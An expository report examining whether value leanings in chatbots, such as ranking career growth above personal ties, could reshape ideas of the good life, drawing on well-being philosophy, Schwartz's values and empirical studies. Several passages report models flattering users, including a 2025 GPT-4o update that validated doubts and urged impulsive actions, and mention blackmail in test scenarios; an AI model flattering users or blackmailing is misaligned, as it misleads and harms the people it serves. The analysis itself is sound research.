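# How the values built into language models may shape ideas of the good life

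## The question and the ideas it rests on

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and many people now ask them how to live. Suppose an accountant in Leeds is offered a job at a London firm that pays a third more. Her partner runs a shop in Leeds and cannot leave it. She explains this to a chatbot and asks what to do. The reply has four paragraphs on salary, promotion, the people she would meet and the regret she might feel if she stayed. Near the end, one sentence about her partner suggests planning regular visits. Nothing in the reply is false, but an equally accurate reply could have had four paragraphs on her partner and one sentence on the job.

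One lopsided answer matters to hardly anyone except her and her partner, but a great many people ask such questions. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, sampled a million conversations and found that roughly 6% were requests for guidance on what the user personally should do. Careers made up 26% of those requests and relationships 12%. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studied the chat histories of 52 people who already used chatbots for personal matters. Between late 2022 and August 2026, these people increasingly asked for a verdict rather than for help in reaching their own. Only 12 of the 52 could correctly name the kind of help they asked for most. If the replies to all these people lean the same way, they might eventually change what people in general think a good life contains. This report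 is about whether that happens and what anyone should do about it.

A language model can pick up a bias from the way developers make it. The model calculates, from the text so far, how likely each possible next piece of text is. It writes by choosing a piece and then calculating again. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of writing and adjust its internal numbers until its predictions improve. The pretrained model can continue almost any text but gives erratic advice. In post-training, developers use people's ratings, written principles and sample replies to shape how it answers. For example, to improve Claude's relationship advice, Anthropic had the model write two replies to each of a set of invented situations. A separate copy of Claude graded the replies against the company's constitution, a written statement of how the model should behave. Chen, Choi and colleagues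 (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, name a possible source of bias at each stage: cultural stereotypes in the training text, and the personal values of the people whose feedback trains the model.

### What makes a life go well

The accountant has asked two questions at once. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, the philosopher Tasioulas (2022) distinguishes living a flourishing life from meeting our obligations to others. If the accountant promised her partner last year that she would stay, that promise affects what she owes him, however much she would gain from moving to London. Her well-being is how well her life goes for her, and most of the dispute about chatbots and the good life is about well-being.

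Her pay rise counts for less than the reply suggested, because its value depends on what she would use the money for. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) describes the usual view that wealth is valuable only as a means to something else. A list that sets "higher salary" beside "life with partner" therefore compares a means with something she may want for its own sake.

Some philosophers doubt that she needs a notion of well-being to think this through. T. M. Scanlon argued that people weigh particular goods directly, with no general theory of what they have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* responds with a case much like hers, a highly paid job many miles from friends and family, where people do weigh one part of their well-being against another. Scanlon could reply that she is simply comparing a job with a partner, so the example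 is not decisive. But it does show why theories of well-being are useful to anyone judging the chatbot's advice, since they state what should count in comparing the two lives.

In 1984, Derek Parfit divided theories of well-being into hedonist, desire-fulfilment and objective list theories. This classification is now standard, though *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a broader one.

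For a hedonist, well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their intensity and duration, so the accountant would have to estimate the good and bad hours in each life, such as those spent on interesting work and those spent alone in the evening. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person whatever experiences she liked for the rest of her life without her knowing she was plugged in. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do things, not just experience doing them. Similarly, if the accountant's partner had stopped loving her and hid it perfectly, a hedonist would have to count her life as no worse for that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes seriously the hedonist reply that people who value love for its own sake probably get more pleasure from it,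 so hedonism itself can explain why the intuition against the machine is so strong.

On a desire theory, her life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Her wants this week are a poor guide, so more careful versions use the desires she would have over her whole life if she knew the facts, and give priority to those about its overall shape. A standard example is an orphan who has lived in a monastery since childhood and is now a monk. He is offered work outside as a cook or a gardener but stays, because he has no conception of either life. An accountant who has never lived outside Leeds is a little like him, and a chatbot that described London vividly might benefit her.

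Advice can also create desires, which is a problem for desire theories. Parfit imagined a free, plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving for itself every morning, with severe suffering for anyone who goes without. A theory that simply added up satisfied desires would recommend starting on it. Similarly, if months of conversation leave the accountant caring more about advancement than she used to, and she then advances, the simple theory implies that her life has gone better, regardless of how she acquired the desire. Tasioulas makes a broader version of this objection: preferences can rest on false information or be adjustments to oppressive circumstances, so they cannot determine what is valuable. He also suspects that preference satisfaction is close to the default ethics of leading people in AI. If he is right, some of the people who build these models hold a theory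 that makes this problem hard to notice.

Objective list theorists name goods that benefit a person for some reason besides pleasure or the satisfaction of desire. They usually include friendship and knowledge, and often achievement. London might offer the accountant more achievement and Leeds more love. Critics find such lists élitist because they imply that something can be good for people who neither want nor enjoy it. Some defenders answer that a listed good benefits a person only when she also wants or enjoys it. Goods of this kind may also have no common measure. In Tasioulas's example, teaching may suit someone better than surgery, but there may still be no single best profession for her, only several that are no worse than one another. If the accountant's options are like that, neither was wrong, and the reply pushed her on a choice that was properly open. Tasioulas thinks people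 express and develop their characters partly through such choices.

Eudaimonist views take their name from *eudaimonia*, the Greek word usually translated as "happiness". Aristotle argued that the characteristic activity of human beings is the exercise of reason, and that their good lies in exercising it well, in accordance with the virtues. Many philosophers treat this as a kind of objective list theory that also explains why the items belong on the list. An Aristotelian would ask what kind of person each life would make the accountant, whether the London work would stretch her abilities, and whether staying would show loyalty or only timidity. Critics usually object that Aristotle conflated being an excellent example of a human being with doing what is best for oneself, when someone might do the first without the second.

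A follower of any of these theories could recommend either city, depending on the details. So the chatbot's lopsided reply shows at most a weighting of some goods over others, not that its makers built in hedonism or Aristotle's theory. Philosophers and psychologists have different tools for studying such weightings.

### A person's conception of the good

Nearly everyone has some view of what is worth having in life, though few people hold a theory of well-being. The political philosopher John Rawls called such a view a conception of the good. In *Justice as Fairness* (1985), he described it as normally containing a more or less determinate scheme of final ends, the things a person wants for their own sake, together with attachments to other people and loyalties to groups. It also includes a religious, philosophical or moral view of the world that gives these ends and attachments their significance.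 The reference entry *Conception of the good* (2014) quotes his later, shorter definition, which begins "an ordered family of final ends and aims". The order matters because two people who care about the same things can live very differently if they rank them differently.

Rawls held that when we are attached to someone, that person's flourishing is part of our own conception of the good. So the accountant's partner is more than a reason to turn down the London offer. If the shop fails after she leaves, something she cares about for its own sake has gone badly.

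Rawls also expected people's conceptions of the good to change, usually slowly but sometimes suddenly, as when Saul of Tarsus became Paul the Apostle. He credited citizens with the capacity to form, revise and rationally pursue such a conception, and counted this capacity as part of their freedom. So someone whose priorities change after talking to a chatbot has not necessarily been harmed. That depends on whether she revised her view on grounds she could examine and accept, or whether it changed without her noticing.

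Rawls thought that free societies have contained profound and lasting disagreement about the good life at least since the Reformation. If he was right, a society's shared conception can only be a pattern in which goods most members rank high and which lives they regard as normal or admirable.

### Schwartz's circle of values

To find out whether rankings of values have moved, researchers need to measure them, and most studies of language models use a method from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. He distinguishes ten and arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values have similar motives, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict because actions that serve one hinder the other. The circle divides into four groups along two dimensions,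 with openness to change opposite conservation and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence.

| Group | Values in the group | In the accountant's case |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | A new city, a course she sets herself |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | A settled home, her family's expectations |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Promotion, status, command of money |
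| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | Care for her partner |

The tenth value, hedonism, lies between openness to change and self-enhancement. It is the goal of pleasure for oneself, which a person can rank high or low. The hedonist theory of well-being is the claim that pleasure is what makes anyone's life go well, however highly that person ranks it.

Schwartz gives achievement and benevolence as an example of conflicting values, since people who pursue their own success are likely to have less room to help those who need them. The accountant faces a similar difficulty. Such conflicts are why researchers measure value priorities, the importance of one value relative to others. Almost anyone will agree that love and achievement both matter, so it is more informative to learn which takes priority when they conflict.

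The circle has fairly good support. Schwartz reports evidence for its structure from samples in 67 nations, and when researchers in 18 countries added local values that they thought he might have missed, no new basic value emerged. In *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues later divided the same circle into 19 narrower values. More recently, Chen and colleagues took 5,728 real dilemmas from Reddit, such as whether to move to a city or stay in a small town. They had a language model name the value behind each option, then grouped the results into four clusters that closely match Schwartz's four groups. The match is less independent than it looks, because the researchers fixed the number of clusters at four and a language model drafted the names.

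Their method also attached a single value to each option, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Staying in Leeds would serve both benevolence and security, so recording only one would misdescribe the choice. A score on Schwartz's values also doesn't capture a whole conception of the good in Rawls's sense, which would include the accountant's love for this man as well as the high rank she gives benevolence.

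### The argument in four claims

The worry that chatbots are changing ideas of the good life combines several linked claims, which people who share the worry do not always distinguish.

Claim 1: Language models have stable leanings about how to live.

Claim 2: Those leanings affect the people who consult the models.

Claim 3: The effects add up to a change in shared conceptions of the good life.

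Claim 4: Such a change calls for public scrutiny and steering.

The reply the accountant received is not, on its own, evidence for Claim 1, because she may have written six lines about the salary and one about her partner, and the reply may have kept those proportions. The claim would be false if the tilt vanished or reversed whenever someone reworded the question, swapped the order of the options or told the story from the partner's side. It would also be false if models only flattered users by repeating their own leanings, because the tilt would then vary from user to user. Chen and colleagues found that three models favoured growth over personal ties, but the models were making forced choices between two options, which is quite different from giving advice in a conversation.

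Claim 2 needs a comparison with what people would have thought otherwise. Anthropic concedes that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind. An experiment by Luettgau and colleagues (2025), which *Tailored to you* (2026) cites, gets a little closer to showing influence. After twenty-minute conversations with an AI, people reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. Yet the accountant could take the advice, move to London and still rank love above career. The claim would be false if researchers randomly assigned people to advisers with opposite leanings and the groups ended up with the same choices and priorities. If their priorities differed for a week and then drifted back, the advice would have produced a value shift but not a lasting value change. A conversation that changed only the accountant's decision might also change her priorities later,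 through the life she went on to lead. Schwartz observes that people tend to give more importance to values their circumstances let them pursue; workers whose jobs allow freedom of choice come to value self-direction more and conformity less.

Even if models affect individuals, those effects might not change the population as a whole. Rival models could lean in different directions, and friends and parents might counter a model's influence. Values also change for other reasons. Schwartz expects generations who grew up in security and prosperity to care more about self-direction and stimulation, and less about tradition and conformity, so one would expect a drift towards independence in many countries even without chatbots. Claim 3 would be false if priorities moved no further among heavy users of the models than among otherwise similar people who rarely use them, and if nothing spread from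 the users to everyone else. The claim covers both a shift in the average ranking and a loss of variety between people (homogenisation), and either could happen without the other.

Claim 4 is a value judgement and does not follow from the other three. It would be false if the change mostly left people better informed about lives they might lead, as a visit to the grange might have done for the monk, if users could easily correct the tilt for themselves, or if public steering would do more damage than the tilt. The last possibility is serious. Rawls thought that public agreement on conceptions of the good was impossible unless the state infringed basic liberties, so anyone who wants citizens to steer a model's values has to explain how this differs from a majority imposing its favourite way of life. On the other hand, Cheng and colleagues point out that if many people defer to the same few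 systems on personal questions, the companies that provide those systems gain disproportionate influence over people's values. Someone could reasonably want that influence examined before anyone has proved Claim 3.

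## What it means for a model to have a value disposition

A value disposition is a model's stable tendency to favour some values over others in its answers, across wordings and situations. Suppose a thousand people facing the accountant's choice wrote to the same chatbot. Some would mention the salary first and others the partner. Some would ask whether to accept the job, and others whether they would be mad to refuse it. For a few, the person left behind would be an ailing father instead of a partner. If nearly all the replies gave more weight to the job, the model would have a disposition to favour achievement over benevolence.

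A claim that a model has a value disposition covers prompts that nobody has sent, much as a glass in a cupboard is fragile because of what would happen if someone dropped it. Researchers can only test a sample of prompts and estimate how the model would respond to the rest. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked a model fifty questions on each of eleven topics, such as immigration, and collected five replies to each question. Another model then estimated how likely each reply was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. They define the model's value on a topic as the average of those probabilities over all the questions and replies on that topic.

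An average can hide the lack of a stable leaning, though. A model that supported immigration whenever the question sounded friendly to it, and opposed it whenever the question sounded hostile, could score half and half, as could a model that replied at random. Anyone measuring a disposition therefore needs to know how much the answers vary across wordings as well as their average.

### Neighbouring ideas

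Whether a model with a value disposition also holds the value depends on one's theory of mind. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes narrow dispositionalists, who think that to desire something is just to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On that view, a model might well have desires. Wide dispositionalists also require dispositions to have conscious experiences, and representationalists require more of the model's internal workings. A user gets the same reply whichever view is right. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that treating highly capable models as if they had beliefs predicts their choices well, but that a sceptic could accept this and still deny that they believe anything.

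Stating a value is also different from being disposed to act on it. A model asked what it cares about most may reply "honesty and kindness", but that is a single answer to an unusual prompt and may not predict its other answers. Similarly, if a user tells a chatbot to answer as a Benedictine monk, it will praise obedience, but that shouldn't be counted as the model's own leaning.

Philosophers of technology also discuss values designed into an artefact. Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes argued, roughly, that an artefact embodies a value when its makers designed it for the sake of that value and its design can serve it. A sea dike embodies safety in this sense. But a model can have a value disposition that nobody intended. A chatbot might put careers before partners even if its company never wanted that, and a company that wanted the reverse might fail to get it. A developer's stated aims are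 therefore direct evidence about the design, but only indirect evidence about the model.

### Stability under rewording

*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) gives the obvious requirement that a model's answer should stay the same when a question is asked differently. People don't fully meet this requirement either, since the order and framing of survey questions affect their answers. Researchers therefore need to check whether trivial changes to a question move a model's answers by more than the leaning they claim to have found.

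In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion-survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. Then they reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between the human answers of different countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher who used the survey to decide which nation a model most resembled might therefore have reached a different conclusion by reversing the order of the options.

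They also tested choices by asking the models to compare cover letters that differed in cultural tone. Some leanings were much less stable than others. Having a model explain itself before rating the letters greatly changed its apparent preference for long-term over short-term thinking (an effect of 0.77), but barely changed its attitude to hierarchy (0.015).

Later work has added to the doubts. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, used the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, in three languages and five countries. The results depended on whether the model reasoned before answering and on whether he took its most likely answer or sampled from several, so the method could overstate or understate the model's similarity to people. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave inconsistent answers to over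 half of the queries in a subjective task, predicting the emoji in a tweet, when the researchers ran each query five times. However, inconsistency about emoji may not extend to questions of value, such as whether having a partner matters.

I think the sceptics' results rule out reading a disposition off one questionnaire in one format.

These findings do not show that models have no stable leanings, and Khan and colleagues accept that stability may hold in particular circumstances. The solution is to vary irrelevant features of the question deliberately and count only the leanings that persist, as survey researchers do with people. The accountant also did not send a multiple-choice item, and whether a model's answers change between formats that never occur in a conversation is fairly weak evidence about its advice.

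### Coherence among the values

People's values are correlated in a known pattern. On Schwartz's circle of values, people who rate self-direction highly tend to rate stimulation highly too, and conformity lower. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. They used a questionnaire with 57 items, each of which describes a person and asks how similar the respondent is to that person. Each model completed it 300 times under each of five prompts, and the researchers compared the results with those of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups.

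The models' answers to a plain prompt did not follow the human pattern. Of nineteen values, GPT-4 ranked obeying rules first, which people ranked sixteenth, and caring for those close to it eighteenth, which people ranked first. The pattern did appear when the prompt told the model to answer as a person with one particular value, such as protecting nature. Gemini's score fell from 0.87 to 0.11 on a measure where zero is a perfect match with the circle of human values. Most of the models scored the assigned value's neighbours on the circle high and its opposites low, although the prompt mentioned only one value.

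This shows that models can play the role of a coherent person. The failure under the plain prompt is less damning than it looks, because the circle is a pattern across different people and the plain prompt produced nearly the same respondent every time. One person filling in the form 300 times would not produce a circle either. The models' inconsistent answers to items that measure the same value are more worrying. But these models date from 2023 and 2024, so the result is now mostly of historical interest.

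In 2025, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering*, reported much more coherence. They offered 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving $5,000 or a ceramic coffee mug, and made the model pick one. They asked about each pair 20 times, half of them with the order reversed. Then they tried to explain the choices by giving each outcome *x* an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), so that the probability of picking *x* over *y* is

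P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

Here Φ is the standard bell-curve function that turns a gap into a probability. Two outcomes with equal averages give 50%, and a gap that is large compared with the spreads gives nearly 100%. If the choices were arbitrary, no set of utilities would predict new choices. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 92.0% of the choices the researchers had held back, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model picks A over B, B over C and C over A.

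A model needs only general knowledge to show some of this coherence, such as ranking $5,000 above a mug. Khan and colleagues found a more serious problem with one of the study's best-known results, that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. They also got a ranking when they asked about the same countries without a neutral option, but when they added "no preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

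They concluded that such answers depend largely on how researchers ask. Yet a model that chooses "no preference" every time is answering very consistently, and it seems disposed to treat lives as equal, with a weaker bias that appears only when it has to break a tie. Whether the disposition or the bias matters more depends on how the model is used. Even when its written advice reaches a neutral verdict, a chatbot has to choose how much space to give each consideration. It can always tell the accountant that the decision is hers, but it still has to choose whether to spend one sentence or four paragraphs on her partner.

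In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) gave newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, a harder test of coherence. A model should pick a better evening with friends over a new coat at least as often as it picks a worse evening over the same coat. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, ordered from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. On average, preference rose without a dip from the least to the most attractive version in only 59.5% of sequences. The figure was 80.1% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning and 25.3% for the smallest GPT-5.4 model without it. Reasoning helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4, but larger models were not reliably more coherent, contrary to Mazeika and colleagues' finding.

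The standard is strict, because a single dip fails a whole sequence. The same data show a statistically reliable trend in 77.2% of cases, and when models directly compared two outcomes from the same sequence, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. The models seem to have real leanings without a fully consistent ranking, which is enough for a disposition in the sense used here. The evidence is weakest for the topics closest to the good life. With reasoning on, 89% of sequences about life and species passed, but only 39% of those about personal freedom and 43% of those about religion. The researchers left out jobs and recreation because those outcomes had no obvious order from worse to better.

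### What a model states and what it picks

A model might endorse a principle in general and then choose against it in a specific case. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions, each in ten paraphrases, and counted how often a model endorsed a principle. They then counted how often it followed that principle in specific scenarios. The two rates differed by an average of 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A gap of 0.37 could mean that a model endorsed a principle in 90% of the paraphrases but followed it in only about 53% of the scenarios.

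These figures probably overstate the inconsistency. One general question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. In the matching scenario, the model is given the role of Peter and has to choose which of two women he likes. The question is about people in general and the scenario is about one character, so the answers could differ without contradiction. Another general question is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but in one of the scenarios two people die to save the five. Someone could reasonably accept the first trade-off and refuse the second. A third question is whether models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, but the scenario makes the model choose "she" or "he" for a nurse, with no neutral option.

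In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how much the missing neutral option matters. They had 24 models compare 16 values in the abstract and then choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas, and measured how well the value rankings from the two tasks agreed. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation was about 0.2 when it had to pick a side in both tasks. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract comparisons and the researchers ranked the values using only the decisive answers. When models could also answer "depends" in the dilemmas, many did so nearly every time, leaving so few decisive choices that the correlation fell to around zero.

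The most natural reading is that models' stronger stated priorities carry over into their choices, but that forced answers add noise that hides them. However, the dilemmas concern the risks of AI, not careers and partners. Anyone who claims that a model favours one way of living should therefore show that it does so in free-form advice as well as in forced choices.

### A model that mirrors its users

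A chatbot could have no leaning of its own between achievement and benevolence and still behave in a regular way. It might praise ambition to ambitious users and loyalty to homesick ones, so that anyone who knew a user's leanings could predict the reply.

Whether this counts as a value disposition depends on what the chatbot does when agreeing with a user conflicts with another value. Suppose the accountant wrongly believes that her partner could easily move his shop. A chatbot that goes along with this puts pleasing her above being honest with her, and if it does the same with everyone, it has a stable preference for pleasing people over honesty. A chatbot that corrects her mistake but takes her priorities as given favours something closer to self-direction. So a mirroring model can have a value disposition, but its replies to any single user would suggest a different one.

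Actual models mirror their users only in part. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, wrote 3,298 messages designed to get a model to agree with a particular invented person. They counted agreement as inappropriate when the model failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. Across 14 models, putting a matching user profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A conversation with a different invented person also raised it, so some of the effect comes from models challenging claims less in personal contexts generally, rather than from mirroring the particular user.

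An increase of 7 points is small enough that the model could also have a leaning it shows to all users. To distinguish this leaning from mirroring, a researcher could send the same dilemma with an ambitious profile, a home-loving profile and no profile. Mirroring would make the first two replies differ, while a shared leaning would push all three in one direction. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) notes that several researchers want models to align with each user's values, while others warn that mirroring could create echo chambers.

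### Where the leanings come from

The earliest possible source of a model's value disposition is the text it learns from. In *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) describe tests they ran in 2021 on GPT-3, before developers routinely added much post-training. Over 93% of its training text was in English. When they asked it to summarize Australia's firearms policy, it recast the policy as a threat to liberty. They had no version of GPT-3 trained on other text for comparison, so they could not show that the American sources were the cause.

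*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that some value differences between models originate in pretraining. A reward model scores replies by how much people would like them, and developers use the scores in post-training. Developers usually build reward models from existing language models, and the researchers compared ten built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When the models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, those built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about agency, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words about communion, such as "love" and "friends". The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data, and they found it in the pretrained models too.

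That ties the leaning to something in pretraining, though not to any particular text. But an older study, *Beyond Human Norms* (Biedma, Yi and colleagues, 2024), found no significant value orientation in models that had only been pretrained. The two results may be compatible, because a pretrained model can continue text in almost any voice. Its completed sentences might show no overall leaning even if some words are slightly more likely than others.

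Post-training has a large effect, and the example replies seem to matter most. Bhatia and colleagues trained a small Llama model on replies from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. With a different set of examples, the probability of a neutral stance barely changed, and that of a supportive stance rose by 0.15. The WildChat replies came from GPT-3.5, which tended to give neutral answers, so one model's leanings can pass to another through the examples.

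Training on raters' judgements usually changed these stances less, because the replies raters preferred and those they rejected tended to express similar values. One method still raised support on climate change by 0.27. When Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset in which the two replies clearly differed in values, this kind of training reshaped the model's stances.

The evidence is mixed for the common view that raters are to blame for models' flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human ratings to see how much more often raters preferred the more validating reply than the less validating one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third, which drew on raters in five countries. For mistaken moral claims, visitors to a public comparison site favoured validation by 23.4 points, while the five-country raters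 slightly preferred replies that validated less. A model's leanings may therefore depend on whom the developer asks and what they are asked to judge.

Users' approval can have a similar effect. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had started validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened its main reward signal. This account of the developer's own mistake benefits from inside knowledge, but it isn't a controlled experiment and doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the update's other changes.

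There is better evidence that written specifications affect a model's values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification, after pretraining but before the usual fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that documents about Claude's constitution, together with stories of AIs behaving admirably, improved behaviour in situations very unlike the training material. Training on prompts close to the test cut blackmail in the test scenarios but did not improve results on a separate assessment.

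Merely showing a model a list of values works less well. When Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own stated ranking of values into its instructions, its choices often matched the ranking less closely than before, and consistently so for Claude models. A specification seems to shape a model mainly through training. However, these experiments mostly concern serious misbehaviour, and none of them shows that a specification produced, or could remove, a leaning like the one in the accountant's reply. If a developer's document does not mention how to weigh a career against a partner, the leaning may come from the pretraining text and the example replies.

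## The picture of a good life that models favour

The accountant has to weigh advancement against a person she loves. Chen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of how models resolve such conflicts. They used 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums: 3,095 from a women's forum, 1,760 from a careers forum, 484 from a friendship forum and 389 from a men's forum. In each post, someone describes a choice between two options.

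GPT-4o named the value behind each option, such as "fulfillment" for moving to a city and "stability" for staying in a small town. The researchers merged its 2,288 distinct labels into the four groups that resemble Schwartz's. They then showed the dilemmas to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had to reply with only "Option 1" or "Option 2". About 92.5% of the choices stayed the same when the researchers reversed the order of the options, so these answers are more stable than many that models give to opinion surveys.

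The researchers scored each value by how often it won. For two different values *i* and *j*, the pairwise winning rate is

R(i, j) = (dilemmas in which the model picks *i* over *j*) / (dilemmas in which *i* and *j* conflict)

A value's overall winning rate is its average against the other three:

R(i) = [R(i, j) + R(i, k) + R(i, l)] / 3

Suppose, using invented figures, that connection conflicts with growth in 100 dilemmas and wins 40, conflicts with security in 400 and wins 200, and conflicts with achievement in 20 and wins 6. Its pairwise rates are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.30, so its overall rate is their average, 0.40. If growth scores 0.60 against connection, 0.55 against security and 0.50 against achievement, its overall rate is 0.55, which is 0.15 higher. The formula gives the 20 dilemmas about achievement as much weight as the 400 about security, so a value can score badly because of a conflict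 that few people face. Pooling all 520 dilemmas would raise connection's rate to 0.47.

Chen and colleagues published the gaps between the values' real winning rates. Since one value's win is always another's loss, the four rates must average 0.5, and the gaps therefore imply roughly these rates:

| Value group | What it covers | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
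| Exploration and growth | Autonomy, novelty, personal development | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Achievement and impact | Competence, reaching goals | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Security and stability | Safety, predictability | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Benevolence and connection | Care for others, lasting ties | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

Connection came last in all three models, by margins far too large to be due to chance. Growth came first, but its lead over achievement was not statistically significant in any of them. The evidence that models rank connection low is therefore stronger than the evidence that they rank growth first. The leaning is also moderate, since the models still favoured connection in around four conflicts in ten. At these rates, many people in the accountant's position would still get advice to stay in Leeds.

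The gap between growth and connection varied a lot between forums, from 0.07 to 0.13 on the women's forum to around a third for every model on the friendship forum. The one exception to the overall pattern was DeepSeek on the men's forum, where the gap could have been chance. The wide gap on the friendship forum may reflect which friendships people ask about, since they seldom ask strangers about one that is going well. If someone asks whether to keep seeing a friend who belittles her, a model that picks leaving may have judged that friendship correctly, and its answer is weak evidence of how it ranks friendship in general.

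### Whether the models differ from people

The friendship forum shows why an even split is a poor benchmark. A winning rate below 0.5 reveals a bias only if the options are equally good on average apart from the values behind them. If a hundred people asked whether to leave a violent partner, a wise adviser would tell them all to leave, and connection would have a winning rate of zero. Chen and colleagues did not collect people's choices on the same dilemmas, so their results cannot show whether models favour growth more than people do.

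The dilemmas came from a larger collection in *Computational analysis of 100 K choice dilemmas* (Bhatia, van Baal and colleagues, 2025), and people did rate some of that collection. Each participant rated eight dilemmas that set family closeness against financial prudence, or marital fulfilment against money. The main goal was to predict each person's ratings from the features of the options, which worked moderately well (the predictions accounted for 24% of the variation on average). The dilemmas people rated also came from a general advice forum that Chen and colleagues left out. So these ratings can't serve as the missing human benchmark, although they show that collecting one would be quite easy.

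A second difficulty is that each option gets only one label, even if it serves two values. Two of the researchers checked 800 labels and accepted 92% as appropriate. But if GPT-4o tended to label staying near people as "security", only options with little else in their favour would be labelled "connection", and those would lose more often whoever was choosing. GPT-4o probably did not just label whatever it was going to pick as "growth", because the gap was larger in the two models that had no part in the labelling.

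The models also could not answer "it depends", which they often do when allowed. The winning rates may therefore reflect how models break ties more than how they advise.

The questionnaire study by Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people directly. GPT-4 ranked caring for those close to it far lower than people did, which supports the finding about connection. But its top value was obeying rules, which has little to do with exploration, so the study does not support the finding about growth.

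### Advice to do more

Models may also favour a particular view of how full a life should be. *People overlook subtractive solutions to mental health problems* (Barry and Adelina, 2025) compared additive advice (start something, or do more of it) with subtractive advice (stop something, or do less of it). In the first study, 240 people in the United States read descriptions of people with symptoms of depression or anxiety and wrote down what they would advise. They averaged 2.8 additive and 0.9 subtractive suggestions per case. In 121 replies on Reddit's depression and anxiety forums, the averages were 1.9 additive and 0.2 subtractive.

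The tendency to give additive advice is hard to remove. In a later study, the researchers explained the difference between additive and subtractive advice, had participants practise both, and gave them five boxes for things to stop before five boxes for things to start. Participants still gave an average of 3.3 additive suggestions and 2.7 subtractive ones. In another of the studies, 190 people rated purely additive advice as more effective and more feasible than purely subtractive advice.

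But people did adjust their advice to the case. When all of someone's problems were harmful habits, such as gambling, participants suggested about as many things to stop as to start. Their advice was also balanced when they were thinking of a close friend. Barry and Adelina then gave GPT-4o sixteen case descriptions, fifty times each, and it gave more additive advice in every condition, even to people whose only problems were harmful habits. They suggest this may be because it made so many additive suggestions, more than any human participant did.

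People and models both lean towards advice to do more rather than give something up, and the model differs mainly in keeping this leaning where people lose it. Length may explain some of this, since a chatbot that lists ten tips will probably include many things to do. The prompt also told GPT-4o to answer as an American adult, so the result might partly reflect how it imitates people. The researchers did not measure whether additive advice works worse, and starting to exercise may help more than giving something up. Barry worries, in the University of Bath's *Why mental health advice often adds to your to-do list* (2025), that such advice can make mental health feel like "an endless list of chores".

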